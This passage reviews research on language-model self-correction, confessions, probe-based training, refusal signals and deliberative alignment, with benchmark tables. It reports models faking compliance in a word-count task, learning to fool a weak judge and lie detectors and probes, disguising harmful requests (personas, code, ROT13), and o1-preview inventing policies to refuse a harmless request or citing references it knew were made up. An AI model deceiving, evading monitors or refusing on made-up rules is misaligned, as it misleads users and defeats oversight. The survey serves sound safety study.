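Neutral wording removed the losses, but most gains were about a point or less. The few larger gains are harder to interpret. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on maths problems, but its first score was far below the much smaller 3B version's 85.2%. The second attempt may therefore have fixed something other than the reasoning, such as badly formatted answers.

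Liu and colleagues also recommend a temperature of zero. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Suppose the model leans toward one verdict on its draft with probability p. At temperature T, it gives that verdict with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

If a model choosing between two verdicts gives its preferred one 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it gives that verdict 69% of the time at 0.5 and nearly always as the temperature approaches 0. A low temperature therefore prevents random changes of verdict, but it can't help if the model prefers the wrong verdict, since the model then gives the wrong one almost every time. In one set of tests, GPT-3.5 corrected itself less well as the temperature rose, while GPT-4 was hardly affected.

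Liu and colleagues argue that reviewing an answer can help even when the model has no new information because it works much like a chain of thought, giving the model more reasoning to draw on before it commits to an answer. In one test, GPT-3.5 first answered without reasoning and got 75.35% right. When it then reasoned about its answer before judging it, accuracy rose to 75.92%, the same as when it reasoned from the start. If this explanation is right, models that already reason at length should gain less from a separate critique.

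### Errors in the model's own text

A model may miss an error simply because the error is in its own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same wrong statement either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when its own answer began with that claim.

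Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after a user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. This is a clear case of the knowing-doing gap, because the model can correct the same error when it is the user's.

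Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning datasets he examined, at least half the examples contained no words that typically introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Two datasets written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from the first cut its blind spot by 76%.

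Steering also helped Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more of their own errors. Tsui computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for errors in a user's message from the average for errors in the model's own text, then pushed the activation at the end of an error toward the "user" side. Too strong a push made Llama worse again on simple questions. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

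These figures overstate how much a model could gain in ordinary use. Tsui planted the errors, and many were easy to spot. When he took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Every test item also contained an error, so the benchmark can't measure how many right answers "Wait" would make wrong.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 91% of the errors in its own text without "Wait" added. The related model DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering, recovered from 57%, or 90% with "Wait" added. Reasoning models already write "wait" and reconsider in their chain of thought, so they revise before the user sees an answer.

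### Training a model to revise

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward successful revisions. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of a set of maths problems. When they told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found, accuracy fell to 41.4%. The model corrected about 10% of its wrong answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones.

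They first tried fine-tuning the model on examples of successful corrections. It mostly learned to leave its first answer alone. It also learned to correct the kinds of mistakes in the training examples, which were not quite the mistakes it made after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer also led the model to leave its first answer alone. A model can earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, so the reward doesn't favor learning to revise.

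Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can therefore improve only by revising. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ is 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and r₂ is the same for the second answer. With α = 2, the second answer earns 3 points if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if both are right, 0 if both are wrong, and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

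After this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 60.0% of the problems right at the first attempt and 64.4% after revision. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers and broke 2.3% of its right ones. The paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between this 4.4-point gain from revision and the 11.2-point loss before training. Simpler training, using reinforcement learning on single answers, reached 61.8% at the first attempt. SCoRe's revised answers were only 2.6 points better, and they required generating two answers per problem. On programming tasks, revision raised the accuracy of SCoRe-trained Gemini 1.0 Pro from 52.4% to 64.6%.

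SCoRe needs a way to check answers during training, but not afterwards. Maths problems and programs with tests provide one, but most advice has no such check. Training also doesn't guarantee useful revisions. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), refinement made answers worse under some conditions with ReVISE, a 2025 method that trains a model to verify its own answers.

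Kamoi and colleagues include OpenAI's o1 in the same line of research. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to recognise and fix its mistakes while reasoning, so self-correction is part of how it produces its first answer.

### What current models gain from a second look

The most useful recent comparison is *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), in which five models revised their answers without outside feedback, at a temperature of zero. In one test, the models had to find values that make a logic formula true, such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)". Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them is easy because the model only has to go through the brackets one at a time. The other tests in the table are BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert-level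 questions.

Stav and colleagues report fixes and breaks as shares of all questions. Dividing these by the number of wrong and right first answers gives the fix and break rates:

| Model and test | First answer | Revised | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, logic formulas | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 73% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic formulas | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
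| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH written answers | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

On the logic formulas, the models fixed most of their errors and made almost no new ones. On HLE, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose slightly, but only because it had so many wrong answers to fix. At those rates, revision would lower the accuracy of any model that started above about 37%.

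Within BBEH, gains were larger on tasks that are easier to verify and on tasks that need more reasoning. Stav and colleagues had other language models rate the tasks on both qualities, so the ratings are approximate. Revision lowered the score in one word game, where Claude Haiku 4.5 gave clues to lead a partner to certain words. The model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A developer who sees a model change nearly every draft has reason to suspect that it is responding to the instruction to revise rather than to faults in the drafts.

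These results are more favorable than those from 2023, but they don't resolve the objection about compute, because Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote that used the same number of calls. They also did not test any models from the GPT-6 or Claude Fable generation. The small gains for Gemini 3 Pro on BBEH suggest that a separate critique would add little to such models' reasoning, except where an answer is easy to check.

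### Admitting a violation afterwards

A model may be able to report a fault even when it does not fix it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a way to train models to report their faults. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, a system message told it to write a confession. The confession lists every instruction the answer should have followed, whether the answer followed each one, and anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the answer's reward.

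In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard, then produced a letter with "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

Averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all cases, including those with no violation. If it had broken instructions in half the cases, it would have left about 9% of its violations unreported. According to OpenAI, most missed violations came from real confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake. Confessions can therefore reveal mainly those faults that the model recognises.

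Whether the model can see what it did seems to matter. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior from a description of a situation. Their direct predictions were almost uncorrelated with what they did (0.04), and they understated how often they would behave harmfully. Most of the understatement disappeared when the question was about AI assistants in general. As with the blind spot, the models acknowledged faults more readily when the faults were not presented as their own.

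A confession does not correct an answer by itself. If the model that recommended 500 milligrams of paracetamol later confessed that the dose was unsafe, the parent would already have the wrong answer. To prevent this, the software would have to hold back the answer until it had checked the confession, then block the answer or ask for a revision. A revision could introduce new errors, and OpenAI's post does not report how often the model could correct the errors it confessed.

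The training does not discourage the violation either. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare confessions to an "anonymous tip line" that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained. They expect this to make confessions honest, because admitting a fault does not reduce the model's reward. If developers instead penalized the answer for what the confession revealed, the model would have an incentive to conceal the fault.

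A model can get better at admitting its violations without behaving better. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a judge weak enough to fool. During training, the model fooled the judge more often in its main answers, while its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations.

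## Can the internal signal be used to train the model instead?

Training on internal signals has led small open models to correct more of their false claims and to resist more disguised requests. It can also teach a model to satisfy a probe without behaving better, especially if the model can search for answers that a weak probe misses. In the main experiment on false claims, most of the gain still depended on running probes while the model answered, although in principle a trained model needs no intervention at that point.

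### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but a long factual answer may contain sixty claims, and no cheap program can check them all. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as the checker. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, on about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. The procedure has four steps:

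1. **Locating claims.** A probe reads the activations token by token and marks where each checkable claim begins and ends.
2. **Classifying them.** Another probe estimates the probability that a claim is false and flags it if the estimate reaches 0.7.
3. **Intervening.** In a separate context, the model receives the flagged claim and decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it. It then writes a short passage that does so.
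4. **Rewarding.** One probe scores corrections and another scores retractions, each estimating the probability that the passage resolves the error.

In one answer, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signaling business in 2005. In its intervention, it wrote that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition that year and advised the reader to check. This was a good retraction, because the Commission blocked the deal in 2019.

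During training, the model writes 32 interventions for each flagged claim, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If four interventions scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the average would be 0.3, so the update would make the last one more likely and the first two less likely. A correction can score up to 0.95 and a retraction at most 0.65, which encourages the model to supply the right fact when it can. Unreadable text receives a small penalty, and vague text scores zero.

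### Where the 58% comes from

When the trained model answers a question, the software inserts each correction or retraction straight after the flagged claim, and the model continues writing from there. The reward probes also choose the best of 32 candidate interventions. With all of this in place, false claims fell by 58%. The detailed results, averaged over three training runs, show what happened to a typical answer:

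| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Interventions inserted during writing | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Net effect of the interventions on flagged claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points of the reduction in false claims come from the new weights alone. The largest part comes from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after it has just corrected itself. Much of that requires no training, since the original model, with the same monitor and inserted interventions, made about 31% fewer false claims. Training raised the reduction to about 57%, and choosing among 32 candidates added the last point or so.

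The 13 points are a net figure. In a typical answer, the interventions resolved about 3.1 false claims (about 32% of them) and wrongly corrected or retracted about 0.9 claims that were not false (about 2% of them). At those rates, the interventions would do net harm only in answers where more than about 95% of claims were already right. A resolved claim still stays in the answer, followed by words such as "actually, let me check that".

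Of the claims the monitor flagged, 85% were false (its precision), and it caught 56% of all false claims (its recall). The original model maintained between 29% and 44% of the claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged, but the trained model maintained almost none of them because it had received no reward for maintaining a claim. The trained model therefore depends more on the monitor's precision than the original did.

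In about 3% of answers, a bad intervention spoiled the rest of the answer. When asked about the legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, for example, the model wrongly wrote that it did not know the case, then described it anyway and repeatedly retracted what it had written. Other side effects were small. The trained model on its own still made about 63 claims per answer, and its scores on ten standard tests stayed within about two points of the original model's.

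### How much of the signal is the model's own?

The probes learned from labels made by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that could search the web. Gemini judged about 5 million claims and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. The probes therefore imitate Gemini's judgments with little compute, using Gemma's activations. With so many examples, a probe could learn which kinds of claim are usually false, such as exact citations, and also learn to detect whether Gemma has information that contradicts a particular claim.

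Prasad and colleagues tested whether the activations contain more information than Gemma can state. The original model wrote 256 interventions for each flagged claim, and the team selected one using either the reward probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The probes' choices resolved about 34% of the false claims, compared with 22% for Gemma's ratings and 17% for a single attempt. The paper reports that the probes beat the ratings by nearly 15 points, but its detailed results show a gap of about 13. In an earlier version of the project, a model made more false claims after the team trained it on Gemma's ratings.

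This supports the idea of a knowing-doing gap, but the comparison favors the probes, which were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples, while Gemma gave its ratings without such training. Still, the labels don't explain the whole result. Simply fine-tuning Gemma on the data behind the reward probes reduced false claims by 39.4% with the monitor running and not at all without it, though this was a single run.

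The clearest advantage is cost. Computing the rewards with probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while Gemini's search fees for the same job would have come to at least $344,064. The probe figure excludes the labels that the probes needed first. If each labelling request incurred one search fee, the labels would have cost nearly $60,000, and the probes would still have been more than five times cheaper. Gemini supplied the labels and also graded the final results, so any mistake it makes consistently could count as a success in both training and evaluation. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand to limit this risk.

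### Training harmfulness and refusal to activate together

A developer can also train the model to move its activations toward a target. *HARC* does this with the harmfulness and refusal directions, which a disguised request can affect separately.

The team examined three ways of disguising harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. On the prompt, giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, rewording the request suppressed the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. The team then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the model's answer. For personas and rewording, the harmfulness signal came back strongly once the model had begun to write a harmful answer. The refusal signal also came back, but the model kept writing the answer. For code, both signals were much weaker.

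Recognition can therefore return in the middle of an answer, when it could still prevent the rest. But the team found the mid-answer direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so a high score may partly reflect the harmful words already written rather than recognition.

HARC fine-tunes the model to produce both signals on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the similarity between the activation at the last prompt token and the refusal direction. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

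harmful prompt: max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

harmless prompt: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Suppose a request with a persona has p_harm of 0.6 and p_ref of −0.1. The harmfulness term is zero because 0.6 exceeds 0.5, while the refusal term is 0.6, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. The same formulas apply to activations averaged over the start of the answer, using directions computed from that part of the answer.

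The loss has no term that directly links the two signals. The team relies on training to link them by raising and lowering them together, and the two directions did become more similar in the trained layers. One additional term trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts, and another, with ten times the weight, penalises changes to its word probabilities on harmless prompts. Since training shifts the directions, the team updates them every 200 steps.

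The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The harm score is the average severity of the model's answers to disguised requests, as rated by GPT-4o and rescaled to 0–1. The paper calls this an attack success rate, but it is not a share of requests. Ability is the average score on five tests, also from 0 to 1.

| Method | Harm score | Over-refusal | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 |
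| Ordinary refusal training | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.559 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.666 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 |

Circuit breakers, another training method, push the activations for harmful content away from their usual pattern. On Qwen2.5-7B, HARC lowered the harm score from 0.632 to 0.133 and over-refusal from 9.1% to 2.6%. The tests of CAST used its published demonstration settings, so better tuning might have improved its results.

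Much of this improvement does not depend on the directions. On three of the four kinds of attack, training with only the refusal examples and the penalty on harmless prompts lowered Llama's harm score from 0.492 to 0.233, while the full method lowered it to 0.120. The simpler training thus achieved about 70% of the full method's reduction on Llama and about half on Qwen.

HARC helps least with requests disguised as code, where Llama's harm score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. The method strengthens an existing signal, and these prompts produce very little of it. HARC also worked on larger models, lowering the score from 0.618 to 0.064 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 for Qwen2.5-72B. But over-refusal rose at that size. On one of two tests, Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. The team did not test attackers who know how the method works, and it found that a fairly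 small amount of harmful fine-tuning removes the protection.

### Choosing training examples by a late fall in refusal

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe only to choose training examples. They studied reasoning models, which write a chain of thought, end it with a fixed marker and then answer. Their probe gives each token a refusal score, the estimated probability that the model will refuse.

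On harmful prompts, the score in poorly aligned models rose during the reasoning and levelled off at a high value. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where the marker closes the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that performed well on safety tests showed little or no drop. When the team cut the reasoning short and forced an immediate answer, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

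Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as a sign that the model has recognised the harm and intends to refuse. The probe's scores cannot establish this, because it was trained on harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, which differ in both harmfulness and refusal. Its training examples also all came from the final token of the reasoning, whereas the plateau occurs earlier. The plateau may therefore reflect a harmful subject, and only the last score may reflect the decision to answer. That would resemble the pattern Zhao and colleagues found in prompts, where harmfulness registers before the decision.

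The evidence on attention heads is stronger because it involves an intervention. The team calculated how much each head changes the refusal score at the cliff:

s = w·Δh + b

Here Δh is what the head alone adds to the residual stream, and w and b are the probe's weights and threshold term. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the score sharply. Switching off 3% of heads cut the attack success rate to below 10% in poorly aligned models. Switching off many more can make the generated text degenerate, and a head may also be useful for other tasks, so the team tried fine-tuning instead.

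They ranked about 40,000 safety training examples by the plateau score minus the final score. An example that fell from 0.9 to 0.2 would score 0.7. They then trained only on the 700 examples with the largest falls, which is 1.7% of the data. (The paper's introduction gives 1.3%, which does not match 700 examples.) For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the results were:

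| Training examples | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, disguised requests | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 19.0% | 42.7% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 40.7% |
| 5,600 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0% | 6.5% | 40.8% |
| 700 with the largest falls | 5.0% | 6.0% | 41.7% |

Training on the 700 examples achieved most of the improvement, with a slightly smaller loss of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. But the team did not compare this with training on 700 random examples, so it is unclear how much the selection mattered. They also did not report over-refusal, which safety fine-tuning often increases.

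Selecting data this way carries little risk that the model will learn to evade the signal, because the model learns from the text of safe answers and training doesn't reward it for changing its refusal score. The risk is greater when the score affects the reward.

### When a model learns to fool the probe

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) creates an incentive to lie and tests whether a lie detector can counter it. In one of its 65,000 examples, an app's internal log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. One prepared answer admits the incident and the other denies it.

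A detector, trained on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, influenced how the team labelled such pairs. They gave a truthful answer a value of 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. These values represent human raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood unless something warns them. If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie picked at random is worth on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

This exceeds the value of the truth only when p is below one third. Yet when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the original lies, models lied in more than 85% of their answers after reinforcement learning. At catch rates near 70%, random lying would have been worth less than telling the truth, so the models had learned to produce lies that this detector missed.

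The models stayed honest when the detector's catch rate was above about 90%. A strong penalty for drifting away from the model's behavior before reinforcement learning also kept them honest, even at a catch rate of around 70%. So did direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of existing answers and so gives the model little chance to learn what gets past the detector. With DPO, models lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic catch rates.

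The main safeguard in *Features as Rewards* is that the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model therefore cannot earn a reward by changing its own activations. But it could still evade the probes by changing what it writes, as Cundy and Gleave's models did when their detector read the original model's activations.

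Prasad and colleagues found little sign of such evasion. During training, the share of correctly flagged false claims that the model properly resolved rose from 17% to 52%, according to Gemini's web-based grading. A model that had only learned to fool the reward probes would not have improved on that measure. The incentives also differed, since their model earned nothing for making a false claim, whereas Cundy and Gleave deliberately gave undetected lies the highest reward. Ordinary human feedback may resemble Cundy and Gleave's setup if raters prefer a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training could lead to evasion.

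### Updating the probe during training

Evasion is easiest when training adjusts a model's own activations to lower a probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on models that comply with harmful requests, including a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. For each token in an answer, the loss with a single probe is

max(0, 1 + z)

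where z is the probe's score and a positive value indicates harm. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the loss, and one with a score of −1 or below adds nothing. When the team kept the probe fixed, the models moved their activations to the harmless side and still gave harmful answers. When they refitted the probe after each update to the model, harmful answers became much less common. The refitted probe learns from the same labelled texts each time, so it can follow the property as the model's representation of it changes. HARC's regular updates to its directions serve a similar purpose.

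The trained models rarely refused. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". This prevents the harm, but a model that misreads requests could also frustrate people with legitimate ones, and the team's standard ability tests might not reveal the problem. The honesty results look more useful. Qwen3-14B originally agreed to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, but it challenged the premise after being trained against a deception probe. In both settings, newly trained probes could still detect the unwanted property about as well as before.

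*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested two ways of training Gemma-3-1B with a probe, one of which used DPO. The model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, a probe was used to pick the least and most toxic, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and newly trained probes still detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.93. When an ordinary text classifier was used to pick the replies instead, toxic replies fell to 11%, but the AUROC of new probes dropped to 0.77.

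The other method added the probe's toxicity estimate as a penalty while the model learned from toxic comments. This barely helped: 35% of replies were toxic, compared with 38% without the penalty. The probe also became slightly less accurate on the trained model, though new probes recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. Each result comes from one training run and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 14% and 11% is only three replies.

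Both studies suggest that a developer can keep monitoring a model after training it against a probe if they fit a new probe. This requires new examples with reliable labels, which are hard to obtain for deception. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitoring out of the training process. In their experiment, many of the deceptive model's answers scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

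## How does training a model to reason over written safety rules work?

The developer shows a model the rules while it reasons and answers, then trains it to produce the same reasoning without the rules in the prompt. OpenAI trained its o1 models this way, and they resisted disguised harmful requests much better than GPT-4o. Part of the gain comes from giving a model time to apply what it already knows, but the experiments don't fully separate this from the effect of learning new rules.

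### What earlier safety training left out

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) attributes many safety failures to two limits of earlier training. Models had to answer immediately, with a fixed amount of computation, even when a request was hard to judge. They also had to infer safety rules from large sets of labelled examples, because they were never given the rules themselves.

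Training examples can fit more than one rule. Suppose a model is trained to refuse "How can I kill my neighbor?" and to answer a question about baking bread. A rule against helping with violence fits both examples, but so does a rule against the word "kill". A model that learns the second rule will refuse "How can I kill a Python process?", which is a harmless question about stopping a program. It may also answer a violent request that avoids the word.

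Some evidence suggests that ordinary safety training makes little use of reasoning. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) switched off the neurons that mattered most for reasoning, and the models then did much worse on reasoning but almost as well as before on safety. The paper concludes that refusals are mostly a shallow habit. However, its safety task was much easier than its reasoning task, which may be why safety performance barely dropped.

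### From specification to training data

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the announcement of the method, starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training. The procedure then has six steps:

1. **Add the rules.** Each training prompt has a safety category, such as self-harm or illicit behavior. Software puts the specification for that category into the prompt.
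2. **Generate.** The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer.
3. **Filter.** A second model, the judge, also sees the specification and rejects poor examples.
4. **Delete the rules.** The software restores the original prompt, without the specification.
5. **Fine-tune.** The model learns to produce the recorded reasoning and answer from the original prompt alone.
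6. **Reinforce.** The model answers more prompts without the specification. The judge, which still has it, scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

People write the specification, but no one has to write or label answers. Guan and colleagues consider this important because fewer people will be qualified to label answers as models become more capable.

Suppose a specification tells the model to check any child's medicine dose against the child's weight, and a parent asks about giving 500 milligrams of a medicine to a 12-kilogram child. With the rule in the prompt, the model might reason that it needs to check the dose and that 500 milligrams is too much for a child of that weight. The training example would keep this reasoning but remove the rule from the prompt, leaving only the parent's question.

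### Why deleting the rules makes the model recall them

Fine-tuning makes the recorded text more probable by reducing the loss

loss = −Σ ln P(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over every token in the reasoning and the answer. Suppose ten of those tokens quote a rule. If the rule were still in the prompt, the model could copy it. It might give each token a probability of 0.95, for a total loss of about 0.5, which leaves almost nothing to learn. Without the rule, it might give each token a probability of 0.2, for a loss of about 16. Training can reduce that loss only by changing the weights so that a question about a child's medicine makes the words of the rule likely. This technique is called context distillation, because it moves information from the prompt into the weights.

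The model also has to learn which rules apply to a request. When it generates the training data, a category label identifies the relevant part of the specification. A real user's request has no label, so the model has to work out the category itself.

In the reinforcement stage, the judge scores only the final answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* explains why with a story about a history teacher who graded pupils' reflections on how they had done their homework. The pupils all claimed to have sought out novel primary sources, but they had used Wikipedia. A model rewarded for its chain of thought could similarly learn to write reasoning that the judge scores highly, even if it reached its answer another way.

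*Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI graded some models' chains of thought by mistake. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

### An encoded request, step by step

In OpenAI's published example, a user sends o1 a request written in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "What's" becomes "Jung'f". The user tells o1 to respond in plain text but not to print the decoded message.

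In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message and finds a request for ways to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing the owner. It reasons that running such a site may be legal, but that avoiding the police suggests a crime. It then consults the policy and classifies the request as seeking help with breaking the law. It also notes that the user encoded the message to get around the rules. It answers with a one-sentence refusal, in the style OpenAI's guidelines prescribe for such cases.

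Decoding the request may be a large part of why the method works here. The encoded text looks nothing like an ordinary harmful request, and HARC, the method that trains harmfulness and refusal to activate together, helped least when a disguise left little harmfulness signal to strengthen. Once o1 has written the request in plain English, later steps can respond to it as they would to an undisguised one. OpenAI chose this example, though, so it shows how the method can work but not how often it does.

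### What the model sees under each method

Human-feedback training, Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment can all start from written rules. They differ in how much of those rules reaches the model in training:

| | Human feedback | Constitutional AI | Deliberative alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the rules | Human raters | A model | A model |
| What the model learns from | Ratings of answers | Revised answers, then ratings | Reasoning and answers, then ratings |
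| Rules in the training text | No | No | Yes, within the reasoning |
| Reasoning before each answer | No | No | Yes |

Constitutional AI drops the critiques and principles before training, whereas deliberative alignment keeps the reasoning, which includes the content of the rules. The two methods are more alike in the reinforcement stage, which BlueDot's *Deliberative alignment* describes as similar to human-feedback training with an AI in place of the raters.

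In Self-Refine, the draft-and-revise loop, the model reasons when it answers, but it follows steps that the prompts set in advance. No one has taught it a specification to reason over.

Deliberative alignment makes rules easier to change because the developer can edit the text and generate new examples instead of collecting new human labels. The developer still has to retrain the model after each change, since the model uses the version of the rules stored in its weights.

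### How o1 compared with GPT-4o

OpenAI (2024) published detailed results in the system card for o1, a safety report that came out two weeks before the announcement of the method. StrongREJECT tests harmful requests under many known disguises. Its score, from 0 to 1, measures how safe the answers are against the 10% of disguises that work best on each request. If there were 30 disguises, only the three most successful would count. XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as the one about the Python process. OpenAI also used its own tests, including one with images:

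| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT score | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Jailbreaks written by people: safe answers | 86% | 96% | 94% |
| Difficult harmful requests: safe answers | 71.3% | 93.4% | 92% |
| XSTest: harmless questions answered | 92.4% | 97.6% | 93.6% |
| Requests with images: safe answers | 99% | not tested | 96% |
| Requests with images: harmless ones answered | 48% | not tested | 96% |

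The gain on StrongREJECT is large, and refusals on XSTest did not increase. But o1 did slightly worse than its preview version on three of the four text tests and clearly worse on StrongREJECT. With images, o1 accepted most of the harmless requests that GPT-4o had refused, but about 4% of its answers were unsafe, compared with about 1% of GPT-4o's.

The category scores imply that XSTest has 250 questions, so o1 answered only three or four more than GPT-4o. It answered 17 of the 25 questions about the private details of fictional characters, compared with 11 for GPT-4o. But it refused three harmless questions about discrimination in nonsensical contexts, while GPT-4o refused none.

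These comparisons can't show how much deliberative alignment contributed, because o1 and GPT-4o also differ in their general training and in whether they reason before answering. The disguises also favored o1. Zvi points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed them against models that don't reason about the rules, so attackers could be expected to develop new ones aimed at the chain of thought. These results are all for 2024 models, several generations behind current ones.

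### Invented rules and ignored rules

A model that recalls safety rules from memory can make up a rule that doesn't exist. OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for signs of deception in 102,443 of o1-preview's answers to synthetic prompts. GPT-4o flagged 180 answers, and in 91 of them o1-preview had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, a user wanted help with a study plan for a Chinese university. The model reasoned from universities' warnings about AI and cheating that the plan would count as academic "doping", and refused.

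That is fewer than one answer in a thousand, but the true rate may be higher. The monitor was wrong 8% of the time on a small labelled set. In the large sample, it flagged only 0.17% of answers, so it can't have raised many false alarms, and its errors there were probably mostly missed cases.

A model can also recall a rule correctly and break it. In 43 of the flagged answers, o1-preview gave information that its chain of thought suggested it knew was made up, usually references it could not look up. In a transcript from the web version of the card (OpenAI, 2024), the user asks for papers on a problem in imaging. The model reasons that, under its policy, "references must not be invented" and considers replying that it can't find any, but it lists several papers anyway. OpenAI searched for the first and could not find it. This knowing-doing gap within the chain of thought resembles that of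 the robot controller, which noted the danger of chlorine gas but still poured the bleach.

### Separating fine-tuning, reinforcement and reasoning time

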